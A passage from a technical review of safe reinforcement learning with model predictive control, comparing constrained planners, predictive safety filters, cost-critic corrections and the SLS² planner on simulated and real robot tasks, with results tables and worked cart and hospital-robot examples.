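The limit is also relative to the policy's average cost. If that average is 40, a plan with a cost of 39 passes, however small the budget is. The target of 0.1 affects the planner only through the policy's training. SPOWL therefore looks for plans that improve on the policy but does not guarantee that an episode stays within a budget.

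### Why SPOWL adapts its limit

Latyshev and colleagues also tested constrained CEM with fixed limits. When the cost estimate included the critic, limits that were too low stopped the agent from learning. The policy was unsafe early in training, so the critic predicted high costs everywhere and few plans met the limit. Performance improved only after these estimates fell below the limit. Higher limits let the agent explore but sharply increased violations.

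Leaving out the critic made early learning faster, because the models had been trained on few violations and predicted low costs. But without the critic, the planner could detect danger too late. It needed a very low limit to stay safe, which greatly reduced its reward. A limit of 1 for a three-step plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

SPOWL's limit starts high when the policy is unsafe and falls as the policy improves. This lets the agent keep learning, but the constraint is weakest early in training, when the agent is most dangerous.

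More than 60% of the actions SPOWL carried out came from the planner. Planning helped most when the robot had to push objects, because the model could predict when an object would end up in a hazardous place. With Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control, the policy alone learned faster than the planner alone. In most tasks, combining the two gave a higher reward than using either alone.

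### Reward and cost in the benchmark

SPOWL was compared with five other algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and pushing tasks. Each agent trained for five million steps, receiving measurements of its own motion and its distance to nearby objects instead of images. The table gives average reward and total cost per episode after training.

| Task | SPOWL: reward | Cost | SafeDreamer: reward | Cost | TD-MPC2: reward | Cost |
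|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, harder goal | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Point robot, push | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| Doggo, goal | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| Ant, goal | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

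SPOWL cut the cost by about 95% or more in every task compared with TD-MPC2, but its loss of reward varied much more. It kept 98% of TD-MPC2's reward in the easier goal task with the point robot and only 30% in the button task, where obstacles move.

SafeDreamer had a lower cost than SPOWL in five of the seven tasks, but in three of those it earned almost no reward. An agent can have zero cost by standing still, since episodes start in a safe place. A technical problem also affected the result for the four-legged Ant, because SafeDreamer needs episodes of more than 16 steps to collect data and some Ant episodes were shorter.

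Setting a lower budget did not reliably make the other methods safer. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a policy with an adaptive multiplier and does not plan, had an average cost of 33.5 in the pushing task with a budget of 2, and 24.2 with a budget of 25. The smaller budget led to a higher cost in three of the seven tasks. The solution to a CMDP must satisfy the budget, but a learning algorithm may not find that solution.

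SPOWL's cost during training was also much higher than the table suggests. In the easier goal task with the point robot, it averaged 0.0133 per step, or roughly 66,500 units over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur before the agent has learned a good policy. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee for every training episode requires a policy known to be safe from the start, whereas SPOWL learns its safe policy through trial and error.

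### When the cost critic underestimates danger

Training tends to make a cost critic's estimates too low. The agent looks for actions with low predicted cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9, although each estimate is correct on average. The critic then learns from these low estimates, which spreads the error to earlier states.

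*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in two existing methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. It compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated cost during training. Dangerous states therefore looked safe enough to explore for their high rewards.

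Training cost critics the way reward critics are commonly trained makes the problem worse. TD-MPC2 trains several reward critics and uses the lower of two estimates, which prevents excessive optimism about reward. For costs, the lowest estimate is the most optimistic. When Latyshev and colleagues used it to train SPOWL's cost critics, the agent committed dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made the critics too pessimistic and worsened the solution, so SPOWL uses the average.

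Errors in the reward estimate can add to the risk, because if a planner overestimates reward and underestimates cost for the same plan, a dangerous shortcut can look both rewarding and safe. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) cites evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates future reward. Its own planner subtracts a penalty when its reward critics disagree, but it has no safety constraint.

### Correcting the cost estimate

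An early correction, from *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021), adds a margin to the cost predicted by the world model. It replaces the cost $c$ with $c+\kappa u$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty. After each episode, the method raises $\kappa$ if the real cost exceeded the budget and lowers it otherwise. Adjusting $\kappa$ changes how pessimistic the cost prediction is, unlike adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, which changes the weight of cost relative to reward.

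A policy within the inflated budget is provably also within the real one if the added margin is large enough to cover the model's errors. In practice, the required margin can be so large that no policy qualifies, so the method adjusts it from experience. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the method exceeded the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian reached a similar reward only after ten times as many steps and 108 episodes with violations. In an image-based racing task where the car was never supposed to skid, the adaptive method still had violations in about 93 of 200 training episodes.

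*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) questions whether uncertainty is a useful sign of danger. In its example, the model was uncertain in open space, while collision risk rose sharply at the edges of obstacles. Penalising uncertainty would steer a robot away from unfamiliar open space but not necessarily away from a familiar wall. The paper recommends signals based on physical measurements, such as laser-scanner distances, evaluated at the predicted states. Its criticism applies most strongly to planners that penalise uncertainty alone. Ma and colleagues' method also predicts the cost itself, which can identify the wall, but if that prediction misses the wall, the uncertainty term may not help.

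Gao and colleagues correct the critic by storing unsafe states the agent has visited. When the agent enters a similar state, their method, MICE, adds an extra cost $c_I$ to the value from which the critic learns:

$$c+\beta\,c_I+\gamma_c\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The extra cost is higher when the current state is closer to the stored ones. MICE raises the weight $\beta$ if recent trajectories show that the critic's estimates are too low, and reduces it if they are too high. If the hospital robot has hit a trolley near the lift, the critic will predict higher costs in similar places. The memory cannot warn about a type of danger that the agent has never encountered. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than existing methods at comparable performance, but they use the corrected critic to train a policy, not to evaluate MPC plans.

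In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) make the critic more cautious where it is uncertain and improve its estimates in situations that its training data cover poorly. They report about 40% fewer safety violations, with rewards that match or exceed those of competing methods. Raising every cost estimate would also reduce violations, but the agent might then stop making progress.

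## Should the constraint sit in the planner or in a filter around a policy?

A robot can use one MPC problem both to pursue its task and to respect its limits. Alternatively, a learned policy can pursue the task by proposing actions, and a separate MPC problem, called a predictive safety filter, can check each action before the robot carries it out. The filter plans ahead only to determine whether the robot could stay safe after that action.

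### How a predictive safety filter works

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduce a filter that changes the proposed action $a_L$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \|a_L-a_0\|$$

subject to

$$s_0=s,\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\quad c(s_k)\le 0,\quad a_{\min}\le a_k\le a_{\max},\quad s_H\in S_f.$$

The filter's objective contains no reward and depends only on the first action. The remaining actions form a backup plan that brings the machine into the terminal set $S_f$, where a known controller can keep it safe. If a backup plan exists for the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the machine carries out the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that has a backup plan.

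Another constraint keeps the backup plan in regions where the model is reliable. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a designer can build such a filter on any form of MPC, and the filter inherits that form's safety and recursive feasibility guarantees.

### The filter on the cart

The cart that must stop at or before position 10 illustrates each case. Suppose its policy always proposes to accelerate. The filter plans two steps ahead, and its terminal set contains the states from which the cart can still stop in time.

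At position 1 and speed 2, accelerating takes the cart to position 3 and speed 3. It can then brake, reaching position 6 at speed 2, and stop at position 9. The filter has found a backup plan, so it accepts the proposal.

At position 3 and speed 3, the cart can stop in time only if it brakes. The filter therefore changes the action from $+1$ to $-1$ and stores the rest of the plan, which is to brake once more and arrive at position 8 with speed 1.

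Suppose the solver runs out of time in the next cycle, when the cart is at position 6 with speed 2. The cart carries out the stored action and brakes. If the solver works again when the cart reaches position 8, the filter lets the cart coast for one step and stop at 10. If the solver keeps failing, the controller for the terminal set takes over and stops the cart at 9.

The solver may also fail because no full-length plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal controller to keep the machine within its limits, but not necessarily inside the terminal set. So even if a plan ends in the set at one time step, there may be no equally long plan that does so at the next. Their filter then solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. If the model is exact, the rest of the old plan is always a solution, but the filter may find another that stays closer to the policy's new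 proposal. The filter shortens the horizon again after each further failure, until the machine reaches the terminal set.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes another kind of filter, which simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy instead of searching for the closest safe action. If the simulation reaches a known safe state within a fixed number of steps, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the machine carries out the fallback action. The paper uses this filter for a simulated car, which is safe once it has stopped.

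A filter that replaces unsafe proposals with a fallback action needs only one simulation per proposal, but it can be stricter than necessary. At position 8 and speed 1, the cart cannot accelerate safely. If the fallback is braking, the filter would stop the cart at 9, although coasting is also safe. The cart would then have to start again and would reach 10 one step later than if the filter had chosen the safe action closest to the proposal.

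### The pendulum test

Wabersich and Zeilinger extend the filter to learned models by tightening the limits a little more at each later step of the plan. They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate some level of model error. If the errors stay below that level and the first problem has a solution, then with at least a chosen probability the machine stays within its limits at all times.

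They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) while staying between −60° and 185°, so it could overshoot by only 5°. The motor could not lift the pendulum directly, because its torque limit was 0.6 newton metres and holding the pendulum horizontal takes about 0.74. The policy applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and learned only when to switch.

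The model started with a little data from near the hanging position. The filter restricted its backup plans to states and actions where the model's uncertainty was low, and this region grew as more data was collected from the pendulum. The limits were 2% tighter at the first predicted step and about 36% tighter at step 19. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these values by repeated simulation instead of calculating them from the proof.

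After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of movement, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the learning policy broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. This single demonstration doesn't measure how often the filter would fail.

### What each design gives up

A filter needs a model of the machine's motion and its limits, but not of the task. Suppose nurses rate each of the hospital robot's deliveries. A policy can learn from these ratings by trial and error, whereas a planner would need a model that predicts the rating for every candidate sequence of actions. The same filter can work with a different policy or with a human. Wabersich and Zeilinger give the example of a student driver whom the filter overrules when necessary. They add that keeping a system safe is generally easier than finding the best way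 to do a task within its limits.

The filter's drawback is that it doesn't account for how a correction affects the task. Suppose the robot's policy proposes driving straight toward a patient, and steering 12° to the left or 15° to the right would be safe. The filter steers left because that is the smaller change, even if the ward is on the right and the left-hand route takes 20 seconds longer. A planner that predicts the whole delivery would steer right.

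Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* that a policy and a separate filter can also keep conflicting, as a planner and a filter can when the planner does not model the filter. Coker and Cui's remedy is to apply the filter inside the planner's predictions, but this again requires a model of the task.

A planner has a different weakness in long tasks, because it can compare rewards only within its horizon unless it also has an estimate $V$ of the reward that follows. A trained policy can take distant rewards into account without a long plan. Both designs require online optimisation, since they solve an MPC problem at every step, but a filter's horizon only has to be long enough for the system to reach safety.

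How often the filter intervenes is a useful guide to choosing between a filter and a planner. The filter's objective ignores the reward, which hardly matters if the filter accepts nearly every action. If it corrects most actions, however, that objective largely determines how the robot behaves, and a planner is likely to perform better if a good model of the task is available. Koller and colleagues' scheme lies between the two because it computes a safety plan and a performance plan that must share their first action.

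Both designs normally require the designer to write down the constraints. When the constraints are unknown, *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MPC to check an action by testing whether the machine could return to a state known to be safe. This test relies on the assumption that a machine can never leave an unsafe state, as when a drone has crashed or run out of fuel. It would not enforce the hospital robot's half-metre rule, because a robot that comes within 40 cm of a patient can easily back away.

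Moving obstacles also make the guarantee difficult, because the terminal set can change with time. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, there is no known straightforward way to include such a set and still guarantee that the filter's problem always has a solution.

### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter protects the machine during training, but the reward then doesn't reflect how unsafe the policy's proposed action was. Suppose the highest safe speed near a patient is 0.5 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.6 or 2 m/s, the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and the reward is the same, so training doesn't favor the smaller violation. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

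How much this matters depends on where the designer places the filter during training. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns which rewards follow from its proposals, and the learning algorithm stays the same. The critic must learn from data that all proposed speeds above 0.5 m/s are equally good.

The designer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy. Training then calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. With a proposed speed $a$, the executed speed is

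$$a_{\text{safe}}=\min(a,\,0.5).$$

Above 0.5, the derivative is zero, so the training signal for speed disappears. The policy can still learn to steer if it also chooses a steering angle that the filter doesn't change.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the highest achievable value is the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. After they added measures against aliasing, this design matched or outperformed a similarly improved version of the other in a range of environments.

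A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the policy loses 0.1 points for proposing 0.6 m/s and 1.5 points for proposing 2 m/s, so it learns to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way often outperformed agents trained with a constant penalty or no penalty, and a later study that confirmed this on real drones.

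The agent also has to assign the reward to the right action. A policy that samples its actions learns by making successful ones more likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that the update must use the action the policy proposed rather than the one the machine carried out. If the policy proposed 2 m/s and the filter reduced it to 0.5 m/s, the update should change the probability of proposing 2 m/s. The result also covers MPC filters if the filter's objective doesn't depend on the policy's parameters and the optimisation problem meets standard regularity conditions.

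Aliasing can slow learning, but a filter need not reduce the reward the agent eventually achieves. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an optimal policy for the filtered environment, if it keeps running through the same filter, achieves as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. The filter must also allow the best safe behaviour, not just block unsafe actions.

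This result weakens the objection that filters ignore later reward. A policy that trains with the filter experiences the slow left-hand route whenever it proposes driving straight at the patient, so it can learn to propose 15° to the right instead. The objection is stronger when a designer adds the filter after training. But without a penalty on corrections, a policy trained with a filter may keep depending on it. If someone then removes the filter, the hospital robot may pass patients at 2 m/s.

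### Training the policy to do without the filter

Pfrommer and colleagues try to remove this dependence. Their filter, which they call a safety guide, replaces the distribution from which the policy draws its action with the closest one that keeps the risk of leaving the safe set below $\epsilon$ at each step of the plan. Only the first action is random, and the guide computes the later ones itself. This makes the optimization problem convex, so the guide can solve it reliably.

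During training, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-\beta\,d(\pi_{\text{safe}},\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the corrected policy, $d$ measures the difference between the two distributions and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The robot always acts according to $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, so the expected reward comes from corrected actions.

They prove that an optimal policy for this objective needs no corrections in the states it visits, except in a set of states with probability zero. A policy that did need corrections would not be optimal, because if it learned to propose the corrected actions itself, the robot would behave the same way and earn the same reward without the penalty.

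This works for any positive $\beta$ because the guide prevents the violation, so an unsafe proposal brings no gain that could outweigh the penalty. Without such a guide, a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour normally has to exceed the largest gain from a violation.

The theorem applies to a machine with known linear dynamics,

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t,$$

and no outside disturbances. The safe set must have flat sides, and there must be a terminal set in which the machine can remain. The proof also assumes that the network can approximate every policy of the required form, that rewards are bounded and that training finds the optimum. A real network may stop at a worse solution and still need corrections. Designers can measure the remaining corrections in any region of states to find out where the policy is least safe.

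During training, the guide limits the expected number of unsafe states over $T$ steps to $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon=1\%$ and a million steps, that would permit 10,000. Pfrommer and colleagues shrank the safe sets slightly, which gave the machine room to recover before it reached the real limit.

They tested the method on a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. The reward encouraged it to hover close to the ground without touching it, so the best behaviour was near a safety limit. The drone also had to keep its tilt within about 26°. An episode ended early if it hit the ground or tilted more than about 29°. The guide planned 15 steps ahead, each 0.02 seconds long.

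The drone broke no safety limit in a million training steps. When the researchers removed the guide for testing, the policy quickly learned to complete the full 250 steps of an episode. They trained with ten random seeds and report the five with the best average performance, so the results may overstate typical performance. The simulation also used the same linear equations as the guide. On a real drone, those equations become less accurate as the tilt increases, and removing the guide would remove the only check on the policy's mistakes.

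### Computing the safe actions in advance

Another way to avoid online optimisation is to keep the filter but do the MPC calculations before training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use MPC with a mathematical model to compute a feasible set of state-action pairs. A pair is in the set if the machine can still meet all its constraints after taking that action in that state, so the set excludes actions that take the machine past a "point of no return", after which a violation is inevitable.

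For the cart, the result would be a table of the actions permitted at each position and speed. It would list all three actions at position 1 and speed 2, only braking at position 3 and speed 3, and none at position 6 and speed 4. During training and later use, the filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. It no longer has to solve a planning problem within each time step, which suits machines that need many commands per second.

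Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a real laboratory device with nonlinear dynamics and one degree of freedom. They report that the agent explored successfully and that its policy converged stably. This is stronger evidence that the method is practical than a simulation would be, because a constraint violation could have damaged the hardware. The projection still depends on the mathematical model, so a model error could put an unsafe action in the feasible set.

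The device was also small enough for a calculation over all states. Storing the set as a grid with 100 values per variable would take a million entries for a one-joint machine with an angle, a speed and an action, and a trillion for a two-joint arm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* states that dynamic programming, a standard way to compute safe sets, does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. A set computed in advance also becomes outdated when someone moves an obstacle or changes the load, whereas an online filter can include the change in its next plan.

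### MPC as a teacher during training

A filter can prevent dangerous exploration, but it doesn't help the agent find the goal. Suppose the hospital robot receives a reward only when it reaches the ward. If this takes 20 correct choices in a row with three options each, random exploration succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. A planner that has the map and the ward's location can give the agent a successful route.

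*Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Elnagdi, 2026, listed by his laboratory as M. Dawood), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bonn, uses MPC to help train a policy for robot navigation. Training alternates between trajectories planned by MPC and the agent's own trial and error. The agent can learn from the planner's successes and also improve on its behaviour. Elnagdi reports faster convergence and includes an experiment on a real robot. After training, the policy runs without the planner, so nothing checks the constraints while it acts.

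For teams of robots that move in formation, the thesis still uses MPC as a filter. Each robot has its own filter, so no central computer has to plan for the whole team. Elnagdi reports that with the filters, training had no collisions and converged faster. The policies also worked with larger teams and on physical robots without further training.

Fixed filter settings can make a robot too cautious. A large safety distance may be sensible in an open hall but leave no feasible plan in a narrow corridor. Elnagdi trains a supervisor, a second learning agent that adjusts the filter's constraint parameters to the surroundings, and reports fewer solver failures and less overcautious behaviour than with fixed settings. But the supervisor can relax a safety requirement, so a designer who needs a firm minimum distance of half a metre would have to prevent the supervisor from changing it.

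The last method in Elnagdi's thesis replaces the optimiser with a learned regulator. Cost critics predict the risk of a proposed action, and the regulator adjusts the action before the robot carries it out. This avoids solving a planning problem at each step and keeps safety separate from the pursuit of reward. Elnagdi tested the MPC-based methods on real robots but evaluated the regulator in simulation. The regulator's safety depends on the critics' risk estimates, which can be too low, and it has no backup plan showing that the robot can still reach a safe state.

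## How much safer are constrained action sequences than unconstrained ones?

The benefit of constraints depends on the task and on whether the plan leaves room for prediction errors. In *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026), a simulated robot arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above a height limit. Without constraints, the arm broke the limit in every run. Constraining the predicted path made 25–31% of runs safe, and also tightening those constraints to allow for model errors raised this to 94%.

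### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of a constraint, researchers have to compare two planners that differ only in that constraint. Both need the same model, optimiser, objective, horizon, task and starting states. Many comparisons change more than the constraint. PECTS had fewer violations than a planner with penalties, but it also used a barrier function. SPOWL differed from the unconstrained TD-MPC2 in its training as well as its planning.

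Changing only the optimiser's first guess can have a large effect on safety. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested several planners with the same learned models and barrier constraint on simulated navigation tasks. One planner improved a first guess by solving a series of convex approximations. It broke a limit in 58% of episodes when the guess was its own previous plan, and in 21% when it could also start from a plan found by random sampling.

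Some test scenes are harder than others, so Younger gave every planner the same 30 layouts and compared the results layout by layout. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) ran planners for four-legged robots on 50 shared scenes. Every planner collided in five of the scenes with moving obstacles. Such scenes raise every planner's collision rate without showing any difference between the planners.

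If the simulator pauses while the planner works, a slow planner has an advantage that it would lose on a real robot, so the quadruped study let the robot keep moving during each computation. Younger gave the sampling planners enough samples to take as long as the convex planner. With equal time, the sampling planners broke a limit in 25% of episodes and the convex planner in 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

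*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends also reporting the horizon, how often the planner replans, its time limit, the safety margin during execution, and what happens when no candidate meets the constraint.

### Measures of safety

Different measures can rank the same planners differently. Suppose two planners each control the hospital robot for 100 deliveries of 1,000 steps. Planner A comes too close to a person for one step in each of 50 deliveries. Planner B does so for 500 steps of a single delivery. A breaks the limit in 0.05% of steps and B in 0.5%, so A is ten times safer by that measure. But A has a violation in 50% of its deliveries, compared with 1% for B.

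Neither measure includes the severity of a violation. With a half-metre limit, passing a patient at 49 cm counts the same as passing at 10 cm, so researchers may also report the size of the violation or the smallest distance to an obstacle.

A robot can avoid violations by standing still, so a safety rate should be reported with a task success rate. The most useful single figure is often the share of runs that reach the goal without any violation. This share has to be counted run by run because it can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If 80% of runs are safe and 80% reach the goal, anywhere from 60% to 80% could do both.

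Average reward can be misleading when an episode ends at its first violation, as in Younger's tests. An unsafe planner then loses all later reward, so a constraint can raise the average simply by making episodes last longer.

Researchers also have to check violations on the actual machine rather than the planner's simplified model. In *AC-SMPC*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that represented a five-sided robot as a smaller rectangle inside the robot's outline. The robot's real shape collided in three of four runs.

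### SLS²: constraints on predictions from camera images

Nath and colleagues' planner, SLS², receives only camera images, without measurements of joint angles or object positions. It relies on three learned parts:

- An encoder compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image, which captures motion.
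- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. During training it predicts five steps in a row, feeding each prediction into the next.
- A constraint checker gives each latent state a score $c$, which should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, which they made by placing the simulated robot in chosen positions. No robot had to break a limit while doing a task to provide the unsafe examples.

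The planner then uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in the checker and the dynamics model. For the checker, the researchers take unsafe images it was not trained on and record how far above zero it scores each one. They use these scores to set a threshold $\eta$ high enough to catch most of the mistakes. A state counts as safe only if its score $c$ is at least $\eta$.

For the dynamics model, they score each prediction error $e$ by

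$$r=e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the usual size and direction of errors. Conformal prediction gives a bound $q$ on this score, and the errors with $r\le q$ form an ellipsoid. The method divides the accepted risk $\delta$ equally over the $T$ steps of a plan. The planner must also stay in a region that covers about 90% of the calibration states, because the bounds may not hold in unfamiliar states.

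The name SLS² refers to system level synthesis, a method that chooses the plan and its feedback corrections together. Let $\zeta_k$ be the planned latent state at step $k$, and let $w_j$ be the prediction error at step $j$, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The real state then differs from the plan by

$$s_k-\zeta_k=\sum_{j<k}\Phi_{k,j}\,w_j.$$

Each matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ describes how much of the error from step $j$ remains at step $k$ after feedback. The most that these errors can lower the checker's score, to a linear approximation, is

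$$\tau_k=\sum_{j<k}\big\|\nabla c(\zeta_k)\,\Phi_{k,j}\big\|,$$

so the planner requires

$$c(\zeta_k)\ge\eta+\tau_k.$$

Suppose each new error can lower the score by 0.1 and feedback halves the remaining error at every step. The margin $\tau_k$ is then 0.1 at the first predicted step, 0.15 at the second and 0.175 at the third. With a threshold of 0.2, the planned scores must be at least 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375.

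### What the theorem guarantees

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for all $T$ steps. The risk that an error exceeds its bound is $\delta/T$ per step, which adds up to at most $\delta$ over all $T$ steps. If no error exceeds its bound, the feedback rule already accounts for every error.

The proof has three main assumptions:

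- Errors during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration data come from expert demonstrations, and a planner that has to avoid an obstacle may move differently from the expert.
- The error sets computed along the plan also cover the errors at the states the robot really reaches.
- The feedback works for every error within the bounds. The planner designs it with a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, whose own error the bounds would also have to cover.

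The theorem only bounds the chance of staying inside the tube, so safety also depends on the checker recognising unsafe states, which has a separate risk. The theorem covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, but the robot replans after every action. The accepted risk in the calibration was 10% for two tasks and 40% for the third, in which two arms move a rope, so for that task the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance of staying inside the tube.

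### Results with and without constraints

The researchers tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to reach a target position without folding its second link back against the first. In Cube, an arm that already holds a cube carries it to a target while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms move a rope to a new position without touching a bump on the table.

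The table shows what percentage of runs stayed safe, what percentage reached the goal, and what percentage did both. The two planners that constrain the predicted path use the threshold $\eta$ but not the margin $\tau_k$. One of them also has to stay in the familiar region.

| Task and planner | Safe | Reached goal | Both | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, no constraints | 0% | 83% | 0% | – |
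| Cube, predicted path | 25% | 92% | 22% | 0.35 s |
| Cube, predicted path and familiar region | 31% | 86% | 28% | 0.35 s |
| Cube, SLS² | 94% | 97% | 94% | 0.36 s |
| Rope, no constraints | 54% | 100% | 54% | – |
| Rope, predicted path | 78% | 92% | 69% | 0.59 s |
| Rope, predicted path and familiar region | 69% | 92% | 61% | 0.60 s |
| Rope, SLS² | 100% | 89% | 89% | 0.65 s |
| Reacher, no constraints | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |
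| Reacher, predicted path | 100% | 97% | 97% | 0.36 s |
| Reacher, predicted path and familiar region | 100% | 97% | 97% | 0.36 s |
| Reacher, SLS² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.36 s |

On Cube, the unconstrained planner lifted the cube higher than necessary, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training. SLS² kept the cube low while moving it to the same goal, and task success rose from 83% to 97%.

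On Cube, constraining the predicted path was not enough to keep the gripper below the limit. A plan that follows the limit exactly leaves no room for error. If independent errors are equally likely to push the gripper up or down at each step, it will stay below the limit for ten steps only about once in 1,000 attempts. The real plans did better than that, but most runs still broke the limit until the planner added a margin.

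On Rope, the unconstrained planner always reached the goal but happened to avoid the bump in 54% of runs. SLS² always avoided the bump and reached the goal in 89% of runs, so the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 54% to 89%. On Reacher, constraints on the predicted path already prevented every violation.

The cleanest comparison is between SLS² and the planner with the familiar region but no margin, because Nath and colleagues kept all other settings the same. They describe the unconstrained planner as using a 15-step horizon, different objective weights and no sampled starting plan. These differences may partly explain its results, including its lower task success on Cube.

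The paper reports 35 runs per task, but its percentages for the two planners without a margin correspond to 36. The margin reduced unsafe runs from 25 of 36 to 2 of 35 on Cube, and from 11 of 36 to none on Rope. These reductions are too large to attribute to chance. The effect of the familiar region is unclear, since adding it resulted in two more safe runs on Cube but three fewer on Rope. Even if all 35 runs are safe, the true violation rate could be as high as about 8%.

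Adding the margin increased computing time by about 9% on Rope and by less than 5% on the other tasks. All these planners were slow, though. The demonstrations for Cube and Rope contain one action every 0.05 s, and SLS² took 7 to 13 times that long to compute each action. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real arms, but they used the planner without constraints for that test.

### A learned filter that did not help

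Nath and colleagues also added a learned safety filter to their unconstrained planner. The filter approximates Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states from which some action can still prevent a violation. According to the 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, computing one exact solution can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables.

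The filter therefore uses a neural network to estimate whether a recovery policy could keep the robot safe. If the current state looks unsafe, or the proposed action leads to a state that fails this test, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

With the filter, all runs were safe on Reacher and none were safe on Cube. On Rope, 37% were safe with the filter, compared with 54% without any constraint. This six-run difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the filter helped. Nath and colleagues report that the filter's network did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones on Rope. A filter with wrong estimates can accept dangerous actions and replace safe ones.

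The researchers also tried Latent Policy Barrier, which penalises plans for moving away from recorded safe states. None of its runs were safe on Reacher or Cube, and 57% were safe on Rope. The researchers adapted and ran both methods themselves, so the results may partly reflect their adaptations.

### Removing constraints from a navigation planner

Wu and colleagues make a second direct comparison, using known dynamics instead of a learned model. Their robot drives through narrow passages with moving obstacles, and the planner is given the obstacles' future positions. A network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the planner's objective.

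The planner has two kinds of constraint. Separation constraints require every corner of the robot to stay on the robot's side of a line drawn between it and each obstacle. Containment constraints require every corner to stay inside the walls. Both allow limited slack and include a margin for errors in the linear approximation.

| Version of the planner | Reached goal | Collided or crossed a wall |
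|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty instead of constraints | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Constraints without slack | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Complete planner, stress test | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| No separation, stress test | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| No containment, stress test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Without slack, the planning problem became infeasible in 14 runs, so the robot stayed safe but often didn't arrive. The stress tests targeted situations in which each constraint mattered and had only five runs each, so they can't be used to estimate how often a robot would collide in ordinary use. The penalty result applies to the penalty Wu and colleagues chose, and another weight might have done better.

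### How much margin is enough?

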